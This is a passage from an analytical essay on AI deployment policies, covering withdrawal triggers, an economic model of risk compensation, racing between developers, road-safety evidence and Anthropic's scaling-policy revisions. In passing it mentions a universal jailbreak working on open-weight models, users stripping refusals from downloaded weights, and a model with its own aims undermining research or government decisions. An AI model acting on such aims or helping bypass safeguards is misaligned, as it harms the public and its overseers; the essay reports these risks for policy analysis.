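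The EU's Code of Practice does have a trigger. If a company that has signed the Code determines that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must act to bring them back to an acceptable level, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The company applies its own criteria, so the trigger is only as strict as they are. But OpenAI, for one, has to record in advance the conditions that would invalidate its acceptance of a risk. If that record listed a public universal jailbreak, the company would find it hard to ignore one.

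California's SB 53 does not specify any event that would require a developer to withdraw a model. It requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that has not led to harm generally does not count as such an incident. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

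O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that companies set triggers before a release and decide who may act on them. They suggested letting more than one person order a shutdown, as Toyota lets any assembly-line worker stop production. In a hypothetical emergency in their paper, the head of the security team shuts down a model while the chief executive is asleep. Some responses could also be automatic, because a fast failure may leave no time for a meeting. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour.

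Automatic triggers would sometimes withdraw a model because of a false alarm, and staff could start ignoring real alarms if false ones were frequent. These risks are a good reason to reserve automatic action for mild responses, such as blocking an answer, but a weaker reason not to state in advance which findings would lead people to withdraw the model.

### What a company cannot take back

A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their framework. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them and can remove the model's refusals. The NBC tests included two models whose weights OpenAI had published, and the jailbreak worked on them about 97 percent of the time. OpenAI could improve the safeguards on later versions but could not recall the existing copies.

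Theft has the same result. If a thief runs stolen weights on a large cloud service, the service might still be able to detect the model and cut off its computing power. The developer would not have that help if the thief had enough computers to run the model independently.

Companies also share access to their models with business partners. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to require any partner that holds a copy of the weights to apply the developer's restrictions. Otherwise a partner could keep selling a model after the developer had withdrawn it from its own website.

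Knowledge that has reached a user is equally hard to recover. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between containing an incident and repairing its cause. If a company catches someone using a model to design a pathogen, it may contain the incident by closing the account. Containment has failed if that person has already circulated the design. The company should still repair the safeguard so that the next person can't do the same, though this won't retrieve the design.

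Hacking is partly an exception. If a model reveals a flaw in a program, the program's maker can fix the flaw, and attackers can then no longer use it against anyone who installs the update. They can still use it against everyone else, and the fix does not recover anything they have already stolen.

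## How safer systems can lead developers to take more risk

Even a safeguard that nobody bypasses can increase the danger if the developer responds by deploying a more capable system. In 2024 an economist published a simple mathematical model of this response, in which other people do the safety work first and a single developer then decides how capable a system to deploy.

### A model with one developer

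The model has three quantities:

- *S* is the amount of safety work.
- *C* is the capability of the AI system, including how widely the developer deploys it. At *C* = 0 the system is as capable as it can be without any risk.
- *k* is the value, to the developer, of life without the risky system. A catastrophe has a value of zero.

The system either causes a catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), which means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −*C*/*S*. It is 100 percent when *C* is zero and falls as capability rises, but falls more slowly when there is more safety work. If everyone survives, the developer gets *C* + *k*, because the model measures capability by how much the developer values it. The developer therefore chooses *C* to maximize

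exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A little more capability makes the prize larger but survival less likely. To find the best choice, take the derivative with respect to *C*:

exp(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*]

This is positive when *C* + *k* is less than *S* and negative when it is greater. The developer therefore does best at *C* = *S* − *k*, or at *C* = 0 if *S* is no greater than *k*. When *C* = *S* − *k*, the chance of survival is exp(−1 + *k*/*S*). If *k* is positive, this chance falls as *S* grows, so more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

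With *k* = 1, the numbers are:

| Safety work *S* | Capability the developer chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival had capability stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

At *S* = 4, the developer does better by raising capability from 1 to 3. Staying at 1 would be worth 0.78 × 2, or about 1.56, while moving to 3 is worth 0.47 × 4, or about 1.89. The developer accepts worse odds for a bigger prize. People who share the danger but not the prize are worse off than before the safety work.

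### Why safety work acts like a price cut

The developer in effect trades some of its chance of survival for capability. A capability of 1 lowers that chance by 39 percentage points at *S* = 2, but by only 22 at *S* = 4. Doubling the safety work allows twice the capability at any given chance of survival, just as halving a price lets a shopper buy twice as much for the same money.

When a price falls, people sometimes buy so much more that they spend more in total. If air fares halve, a family that used to fly once a year may fly three times, and its yearly spending on flights rises by half. The developer responds in the same way when *S* doubles from 2 to 4. Its best choice keeps *C* + *k* equal to *S*, so *C* + *k* must also double. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* triples from 1 to 3, and the ratio *C*/*S*, which determines the danger, rises by half.

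Whether compensation is partial, full or more than full depends on *k*:

| Value of life without the system | Capability when *S* goes from 2 to 4 | Chance of survival | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1, better than the catastrophe | 1 → 3 | 61% → 47% | More than full |
| *k* = 0, no better than the catastrophe | 2 → 4 | 37% → 37% | Full |
| *k* = −1, worse than the catastrophe | 3 → 5 | 22% → 29% | Partial |

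A developer with more to lose is more cautious at first, so it has more caution to give up when the system becomes safer. Most developers presumably think having no new AI system is better than a catastrophe, which would put them in the top row. But this extreme result depends on the model's other assumptions, especially that extra capability is always worth having.

### Adding a release rule

The published model has no release rule. The following extension, which is not part of it, adds one: the developer may not deploy a system unless the chance of survival is at least 90 percent. (The companies' own standards give no such figure.) The rule requires exp(−*C*/*S*) to be at least 0.9, so the highest permitted capability is

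*C* = −ln(0.9) × *S* ≈ 0.105 × *S*

At *S* = 4 the limit is about 0.42, and at *S* = 8 it is about 0.84. A developer with *k* = 1 would choose 3 and 7 if free to, so it goes up to the limit each time. The rule raises the chance of survival to 90 percent in both cases, from 47 and 42 percent under free choice.

But it also turns every later safety gain into capability. If the developer had kept capability at 0.42 when *S* doubled, survival would have risen to 95 percent. Instead, the developer doubles capability and survival stays at 90 percent, which is full compensation. With a fixed limit on capability, all further safety work would lower the risk, but the developer, and perhaps its customers, would lose the benefits of a more capable system.

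The rule also applies to each release separately. If a company makes five releases, each with an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Doubling safety work before each release doesn't change this, because the company uses each improvement to release a more capable model at the same risk. To keep the total chance of survival at 90 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 2.1 percent. At *S* = 4, that would lower the permitted capability from 0.42 to 0.08. But the risks may not be independent. If the only danger were a hidden flaw that would cause harm either in the first release or never, four more releases would add little risk.

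Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a similar problem with a story about a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, which would only make the fall worse. They argue that safety measures likewise make an AI failure worse if three things are true: a failure will happen sooner or later, failures do more harm when systems are more powerful, and safety measures postpone the first failure until systems are more powerful.

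The claim that failure is certain is stronger than it looks beside the others, because a fixed risk limit for each release lets risk accumulate until failure is almost certain. If each release carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe is more likely than not by the seventh release and about 90 percent likely by the 22nd.

One solution is to tighten the limit over time. If the permitted risk halved with each release, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total chance of survival would stay above 81 percent however many releases followed. But safety work would have to more than double between releases for capability to grow at all. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving faster than danger grows, because fallible people have to write and enforce the safeguards and the last steps toward perfect safety are the hardest. They also discuss limiting the damage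 when prevention fails, as a net does for a climber, which gives developers a reason to work on both.

### An upper limit on useful capability

The 2024 model assumes that the developer can always gain from more capability. In practice, there is usually a point beyond which more is not worth having. A pilot who ignored safety completely might save only a few minutes, so pilots have little to gain by flying recklessly even when planes become safer.

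Safety improvements probably increased the number of plane crashes at first. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer. The model's author expects this pattern to be typical: as safety work increases, the chance of survival first falls and then rises.

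The next table shows this pattern for *k* = 1 when capability above 3 is worthless.

| Safety work *S* | Free choice: capability | Free choice: survival | 90% rule: capability | 90% rule: survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 0.21 | 90% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 0.42 | 90% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% | 0.84 | 90% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% | 1.69 | 90% |
| 32 | 3 | 91% | 3 | 91% |

A developer choosing freely stops compensating at *S* = 4, because it already has all the capability it wants. A developer under the rule keeps compensating until *S* is about 28, but it is never more dangerous than the one choosing freely. A rule can therefore increase the share of each safety gain that goes into capability and still leave everyone safer.

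Risk compensation should be strongest when safety concerns make a developer hold back a lot. A critic of the model replied that AI developers were not holding back, in which case they would take almost no extra risk to offset safety work. The author agreed that they were not holding back much in 2024, but expected that to change as systems became both more valuable and more dangerous.

### Misjudged risk

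A developer acts on its estimate of the risk, so if it thinks people have done twice as much safety work as they really have, it will choose too much capability at every level of *S*. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 4, a free developer would choose 7 instead of 3, and the true chance of survival would be 17 percent. Under the 90 percent rule, the same error would lead it to deploy a capability of 0.84, with a true chance of survival of 81 percent. The rule limits the damage, but its protection still depends on the accuracy of the developer's estimate.

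A safeguard that people wrongly trust is especially harmful. If a free developer at *S* = 2 adopts a useless safeguard and believes that it has doubled *S*, the developer raises capability from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61 percent to 22 percent. When a safeguard works better than the developer thinks, the developer compensates less than it would if it knew the true effect, and more of the gain goes into survival.

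For this reason, tests that reveal how dangerous a system is have a different effect from work that makes it safer. They can persuade a developer that has underestimated the risk to hold back. The model's critic argued that much of what people call safety research partly serves this purpose, because it helps developers agree on how large the risks are. Without that agreement, the developer that worries least may be the one that goes ahead.

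### Delay before compensation

The developer in the model responds to safety work immediately, but a real developer may need months or years to build a more capable system, and until then everyone benefits from the safeguard.

If the chance of survival is a yearly figure and the dangerous period lasts two years, the chance of surviving both years at *S* = 2 and *C* = 1 is 37 percent. If *S* rises to 4 and the developer takes one year to raise *C* to 3, the chance is still 37 percent, because the safer first year exactly offsets the more dangerous second year. If the developer takes 18 months, the chance rises to 47 percent. In this example, safety work helps only if the delay in raising *C* covers more than half of the dangerous period.

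Delay also makes compensation hard to measure. A researcher who sees no change in the months after a safety improvement may conclude that there was no compensation when it simply hadn't happened yet.

The kind of safety work also matters. In the model, more safety work makes capable systems less risky to deploy but does nothing for a system with no risk. A measure that mainly protected moderately capable systems would give the developer less reason to move to a more dangerous one. The author suggests looking for measures like this, which make the systems that companies were going to deploy anyway much safer. The model leaves out the possibility that a developer does less safety work of its own when others do more.

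### Competing developers

A developer with rivals has an extra reason to use a safety gain to move faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces a model of competing companies in which the systems they deploy may be just as risky after a safety breakthrough as before it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a smaller effect. In Gan's model, three AI companies divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but a company that gets ahead is more likely to win the market. Each company therefore considers only part of the danger it creates but keeps most of the reward for speed. Gan sets the inputs so that when the companies race, they put half their computing power into capability research and face a 75 percent chance of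 catastrophe.

If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept developing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But the companies would have less reason to wait, because a delay would remove less danger. They would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan considers, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

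The companies probably offset only part of the safety gain because they were already racing and had little restraint left to give up. Gan also considers companies that follow a shared speed limit set for their joint benefit. When safety research improves by the same amount, these companies more than triple their capability research, though from a very low level, and the risk still falls slightly. The percentages are illustrative because Gan fitted the model to a published scenario's assumptions rather than to data on how companies behave.

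A model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is a closer parallel to the release rule. Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. If either firm goes above the threshold, both face a risk of disaster. In one equilibrium, firms that start at the same level below the threshold race up to it and then advance only as fast as it rises. All the safety progress becomes capability, as under the 90 percent rule, but this full compensation is much less worrying because the firms run no risk as long as they stay at the threshold.

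This restraint is not guaranteed. When the danger above the threshold is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is intermediate, the firms may race or hold back, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Safety progress that makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold therefore encourages racing, while progress that raises the threshold faster makes restraint easier to sustain, because a developer that can expect permission to advance soon has less reason to break the rule now.

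Restraint also depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. In another model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), competing firms take the technology at least as far as a single firm would. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

A little experimental evidence supports the idea that competition encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants were also more likely to keep choosing it after both players in a pair had done so.

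### Evidence from driving and racing

Economists have studied risk compensation mostly in cars, where they usually find that riskier driving offsets only part of the safety gain. In the best-known study, published in 1975, Sam Peltzman found a larger effect. He concluded that the American safety rules of 1966, which required seat belts and other devices, caused more accidents but made each one less harmful, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the effect.

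In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) objected that Peltzman had combined deaths that should be counted separately, such as those of motorcyclists. After correcting for this, he found that the rules had reduced deaths and saw no sign of riskier driving. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found that drivers compensated somewhat with riskier driving, but the safety devices' direct benefit appeared to be much larger.

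Some later results are closer to Peltzman's. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. But their sample contained only 32 accidents with a possible or definite injury, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

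Car racing is easier to study because the drivers, tracks and weather vary less. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used records from NASCAR, the American stock-car series. They estimated that making cars 10 percent safer led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If that means 2 percent more accidents, and each accident is 10 percent less likely to injure someone, injuries still fall by about 8 percent. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) also reports more accidents but fewer injuries.

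Racing drivers can also fully offset safety improvements by taking more risk. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The 2024 model offers a possible explanation. Racers may compensate more than commuters because they gain more from using extra safety to drive faster, since even a slight increase in speed can win a race.

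*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) compared speeding tickets across 6,318 car models in Israel. Models with systems that warn the driver of danger had roughly 11 to 14 percent more tickets, other things equal. The researchers then took account of parking tickets, as a sign of willingness to break rules, and found the link only among drivers prone to violations. The study can't rule out that such drivers chose different cars, but it suggests that a safety measure may change the behavior of a reckless minority and hardly affect anyone else.

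The extra risk may also fall on people other than those who choose to take it. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and increased the risk to spectators and pit crews, who did not have the drivers' new protection.

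## Written deployment rules compared with unwritten adjustment

None of the racing drivers had promised to drive faster once their cars were safer. A company with an if-then commitment publishes the exchange beforehand, so if its releases are risk compensation, they are risk compensation by design. A release has to pass three tests to count:

- Restraint: the company would have held the model back without the safeguard.
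- Reason: the company released the model because it had the safeguard.
- Give-back: the release used up some of the safety gained.

A company fails the restraint test if it would have released the model without the safeguard, which in that case only makes the release safer. If a company has had a good filter for a year but launches only when a rival does, it may pass the restraint test but fails the reason test.

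The give-back test depends on what the company would otherwise have sold. Suppose that a new safeguard prevents nine-tenths of the harm from any model, and that the company sells only one model at a time. With invented figures:

| What the company sells | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Current model without the safeguard | 2 in 100,000 |
| Current model with the safeguard | 0.2 in 100,000 |
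| New model with the safeguard | 2 in 100,000 |
| New model without the safeguard | 20 in 100,000 |

If the company would otherwise have sold the new model without the safeguard, the safeguard cuts the risk from 20 to 2. If it would otherwise have kept selling the current model, the risk stays at 2. The safeguard could have cut the current model's risk to 0.2, but the company sold a more capable model instead, and the added risk offset the whole reduction.

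### Applying the tests to Opus 4 and Fable 5

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Not established | Passed for spring 2026 | What Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been late |
| Reason | Passed for the timing only | Passed, by Anthropic's account | Internal records of the release decisions |
| Give-back | Unknown | Probably passed | Estimates of the risk with and without each release |

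Anthropic released Opus 4 under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in which it promised not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". But it had not determined whether Opus 4 was capable of such harm. If the ASL-3 safeguards had been late, the company could have kept testing, perhaps found the model far enough below the threshold, and released it under ASL-2 some months later. Anthropic had allowed for this finding. Nobody outside the company can rule out that it would have released Opus 4 without the ASL-3 safeguards.

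The safeguards explain the timing of Anthropic's Opus 4 release better than the decision to release it. The company had decided before the launch to use ASL-3, so it was planning the model and the safeguards together. The result of the give-back test depends on whether Opus 4 could have helped a novice make a weapon, which Anthropic left open. If it could not, the classifiers had little to prevent and the release gave back almost nothing. If it could, the release gave back whatever risk got past the classifiers.

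The second case is clearer because Anthropic held a model back. It limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations from April 2026, then released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June with new safeguards. This is good evidence of restraint, but the restraint might not have lasted long once other companies had comparable models. Anthropic expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release these without safeguards.

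The evidence for the reason test is mostly Anthropic's own statements. Its April announcement, which Willison quotes, made progress on safeguards a condition of wider release. In June, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's new safeguards "enable us to safely release it for general use". Price and timing may also have mattered. Fable 5 cost users less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which made it more practical for the public, and the two months gave defenders time to find and repair flaws. But Anthropic stated its condition before meeting it, which makes its explanation more believable than one given only afterward.

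Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its layers of defense made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models" across the industry. On the give-back test, this comes close to describing full compensation. If the statement is correct, the company ended up with a more capable model at about the same risk, as in the third row of the invented example. It could have reduced risk by putting the same safeguards on its older models instead.

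Other statements point to a somewhat higher risk. Anthropic rated the risk of novel chemical and biological weapons from the new model as low, but higher than for any previous model. Part of that risk was that a state might steal the weights, which could have happened even if Anthropic had withheld Fable 5. Public release also gave the model opportunities that Mythos Preview did not have. A model with aims of its own could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside governments, and filters for hacking and biology do little to prevent either. Anthropic thought neither danger was significantly greater than with Opus 4.8, which was already on sale.

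The release that best fits designed risk compensation is therefore one where the company's formal policy did not require the main safeguard. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, and its policy did not require that. Under Anthropic's separate legal framework, the new model also fell in the lower of two tiers for hacking, because it could not yet run novel attacks entirely by itself, and Anthropic describes the extra safeguards against hacking as voluntary too. Anthropic set the condition in an announcement and then met it.

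### Growing bolder without a rule

A developer can also take more risk as its tools improve, without stating a condition or deciding to trade safety for capability. Its staff see fewer alarming outputs, feel more confident, and approve a model that would have worried them a year earlier.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a possible example, according to the paper that presents the 2024 economic model. In this method, people judge an AI model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. This makes the model more reliable, but it may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have.

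The suggestion is plausible but hard to check. Human feedback also made chatbots more useful, so even a company with no interest in safety would have had a reason to release them. To apply the restraint test, a researcher would have to identify a model that some company would have withheld without this training, and companies had no reason to record which models those were.

Another objection to the 2024 model is that developers who are not holding back have no caution to give up. But the reply that raised this objection also described a future in which developers do hold back and earlier safety work makes them less worried, and so less restrained.

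By April 2026 at least one developer, Anthropic, was withholding a finished model, which weakens the reply. The reply still has some force because Anthropic withheld that model over one kind of danger and kept releasing other models.

Companies with written policies adjust in this way too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it hoped to narrow the safeguards as soon as possible, but did not say how accurate the safeguards would have to be before it allowed a particular task. In September, Anthropic began letting users of Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. This change may have been sensible, but nobody could check it against a condition set in advance.

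### What changes when the rule is written down

A written rule can fix the acceptable risk before anyone knows which model it will affect, whereas without one the developer accepts whatever risk it is comfortable with at the time. In practice the difference is smaller, because companies express risk in words and the words can change. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" for Mythos Preview and "low" for Mythos 5 two months later. By the release of Fable 5.1, it had also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the worse ratings, but it released the models anyway, and readers could not have known beforehand which rating would have prevented a release.

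The trade is easier to see when the rule is written down. Axios could compare Fable 5's release with the April condition because Anthropic had published both, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was blocking more requests in exchange for wide access. Human-feedback training left no such record. From what Anthropic published, outsiders could tell that a trade had taken place and roughly what its terms were, but not how much risk it involved.

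A company can only break a rule that has been stated, but even when the rule is written down, it may be hard to tell whether the company has broken it. Anthropic's first policy promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that the company had later changed this commitment, but asked whether releasing Opus 4 had technically broken it, since Anthropic had never determined that the model needed ASL-3 protection. A precautionary finding protects users but leaves unclear which commitments the company must now meet.

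Frequent revision adds to the difficulty. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, advises businesses whose contracts cite Anthropic's policy to check which version the contracts cite.

A written rule is worse than an unwritten adjustment if it gives people false reassurance. Suppose a safeguard cuts a risk by 10 percent and everyone believes it has cut it by 90 percent. If the developer never mentions the safeguard, the mistake mostly affects the developer's own decisions. If the developer publishes a rule and announces that it has met the condition, customers and legislators may also relax. One commenter on the 2024 model argued that in such cases a safety project can do more harm than good unless someone tells people how little it has achieved.

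The reassurance about Fable 5 had some basis. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But readers cannot infer from strong safeguards how dangerous the model would be without them.

### The checklist objection

In 2023, critics thought Anthropic's first policy was already giving people too much comfort. One of them agreed that some of the commitments were costly, but could not see how they would ever stop Anthropic from scaling (training more powerful models) if it wanted to, since it could meet its list of security requirements and then go ahead. The critic thought it misleading to call this a commitment to pause, since nobody would use that term for OpenAI's promise to spend part of its computing power on alignment research.

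Another critic made the same complaint about ASL-4. The policy required Anthropic to publish a definition of that level and a plan for it, but set no standard for the plan's quality. Anthropic could have met the requirement with a post promising better security and an improved version of an existing training method.

A defender replied that conditional pauses are supposed to work this way, since a company that meets the standard early never has to stop, which gives companies a reason to start early. The second critic took the security commitments somewhat more seriously because a prediction market gave a 35 percent chance that they would make Anthropic pause for at least a month.

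The critics were largely right that the policy would not stop Anthropic, but only partly for the reason they gave. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements in time for Opus 4. It could not expect to meet the much harder requirements for later models, and in February 2026 it removed the general commitment to pause.

Even if the objection is right, the rule may still have been useful. Building codes seldom stop anyone from building, but they change what people build. There is reasonably good evidence that the policy led Anthropic to introduce its classifiers sooner.

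This complicates the claim of risk compensation, though. If a company can always finish the list in time, it never holds a model back, so the safeguards don't replace any caution. The rule then makes releases safer but no bolder, unless finishing the list also leads the company to attempt something it would otherwise have avoided.

The second critic also said Anthropic could have made a firmer commitment by naming a sum that a state would have to spend to steal a model and having an independent group test the defenses against that figure.

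### How a written rule becomes an unwritten one

Without measurable terms of this kind, a written rule can gradually lose its effect even if nobody breaks it, for example when models become too capable for the tests. Anthropic had a set of tasks for ruling out a dangerous ability to automate AI research. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 exceeded top human performance on all but one of them. On the remaining task, which involved a compiler, it passed 85.3 percent of the complex tests and needed 90. Anthropic stopped relying on the tasks. It now based its conclusion that the model was below the threshold mainly on its staff's experience that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing them, and on the general trend in its models' abilities.

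A threshold's wording can also cover models it was not meant to cover. In April 2026, a model met Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" certain attackers. Anthropic admitted that under "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already met it, because they made people more productive in general. It said that this was not the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text, which it did seven weeks later.

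Under the new text, a model met the threshold if it could stand in for a world-leading specialist, which is clearer but still leaves a lot to judgment. Anthropic gave six small teams 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Three teams included plant disease specialists and three had general biologists. Two of the generalist teams did better than every specialist team. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign of the capability and thought models might now replace top experts in a few areas. It still placed Mythos 5 below the threshold because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. Another careful reader could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

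Three of the revisions came shortly before a decision that they affected:

| Revision | What Anthropic changed | Decision that followed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | Which insiders ASL-3 security had to stop | Declaring ASL-3 security in place for Opus 4 | 8 |
| April 2, 2026 | The definition of the threshold for automated research | Finding Mythos Preview below it | 5 |
| May 26, 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons | Finding Mythos 5 below it | 14 |

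Anthropic said that the April change did not significantly alter the substance of the policy. But its staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than five weeks when they clarified the definition, so they already knew a good deal about the model. Anthropic then concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

These dates do not show bad faith. Anthropic revises its policy and releases models so often that some of the dates would fall close together by chance. A company also learns most about how to define a threshold when a model gets near it, and it would be foolish to keep a definition that covers harmless models. But if the company can always adjust the definition at that point, its current judgment decides the outcome, as it would have without a rule. The written rule still provides a public record of the adjustment.

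Whether a model has crossed a threshold may also start to matter less. Anthropic explains that it may analyze this question in less detail when it has already installed the safeguards needed to keep risk low. Installing them before the question is settled is a sensible precaution, and the shorter analysis saves effort. But the "if" in the commitment then has little effect on the release, which depends on the company's overall opinion that the risk is low.

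A company could limit this drift by judging the first model after each revision under both the old and new wording, and publishing both results. Anthropic came close to this in April, when it told readers how Mythos Preview would fare under a literal reading of a threshold it was about to replace.

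## Whether permission in exchange for safeguards is acceptable

People could object to letting a company earn permission this way even if it follows its written rule exactly and reports honestly on every release. They began arguing about this in autumn 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first policy, when many people worried about AI were calling for a pause in development.

The best-known defenders, Karnofsky, Hubinger and Paul Christiano, had helped create the policies. Hubinger took part in drafting Anthropic's policy, and Christiano had founded the research center where METR began.

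### The case for the exchange

A ban on dangerous models would also prevent their good uses. The model that helped Project Glasswing's members find security flaws could equally have helped attackers. An if-then commitment lets people have such benefits once safeguards address the danger, whereas a halt delays them for everyone.

A condition may also be the most practical way to get a pause. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) argued that people who want a pause must have some idea what would end it, and should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. People with no such condition want a permanent stop. Hubinger sympathized with them but thought a stop unrealistic, because companies and governments would have to give up something they already had. They are more likely to make a promise about future models, which requires little of them today. He thought even a full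 stop was most likely to come from conditions that nobody could meet.

Hubinger described one way this could go well. Companies make promises, and early models pass because they lack the most dangerous abilities. Governments then turn the promises into law. Once a model might be able to take control from people, its developer has to understand the model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. A developer that can't do this has to stop scaling and put its resources into understanding models. Developers who want permission would then have a reason to do the research that safety requires.

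Karnofsky argued that people who disagreed about the danger of AI could still agree to a pause under certain conditions. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if companies developed very advanced AI soon and on roughly their current course. He thought that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a global pause on general improvements to AI and on building the most useful hardware for it. But many people thought the danger remote or manageable, and he hoped they would at least accept a conditional pause. People who wanted a pause immediately could support this too, since agreeing that some conditions justify a pause doesn't imply that only those conditions do.

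He was also wary of badly designed pauses. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next president was likely to cancel it, but that a US law against larger training runs would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even without international enforcement.

Christiano estimated that very good policies, well implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He thought a lasting, worldwide pause that included hardware would cut it further, and that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. He accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a company responsible if it still caused a 1 percent risk of extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Spread over ten years, it is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the most lenient limit in the IAPS survey. A tenfold reduction can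 therefore be much better than having no conditions and still leave far too much risk.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still defends the exchange as part of a "race to the top", in which one company shows the rest of the industry how to build AI responsibly. In an October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos and putting strict biology safeguards on its models. He said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices cost Anthropic money, but thinks that in several cases it had to make them for other reasons.

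Amodei also says this strategy works much better for a company at the frontier. That may be true, but a company could use the same argument to justify almost any release that keeps it there.

### Where the defenders stand now

Hubinger now thinks people should give his original argument less weight. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote in February 2026 that the argument had always depended on governments turning the policies into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely. His plan would eventually have required developers to wait for outside approval, but the laws passed so far do not require this.

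Karnofsky's position has changed less than it may seem. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that he doesn't want responsible companies to slow down alone. When readers quoted his earlier work against him, he pointed out that it had discussed escape clauses and relied on government action. But he has become more skeptical of firm commitments. He now wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", because he expects burdensome rules with small benefits to produce box-ticking and a backlash against safety work.

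Karnofsky once expected there to be a threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. He now thinks that was a mistake, partly because of what happened after Anthropic activated ASL-3. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

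Christiano, who joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, does not seem to have published a similar revision. In 2023 he said he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

The case for the exchange now rests more on benefits and incentives than on the prospect of a pause. This makes the case more realistic, but less attractive to people who supported the policies because they might lead to a pause.

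### A name that assumes scaling will continue

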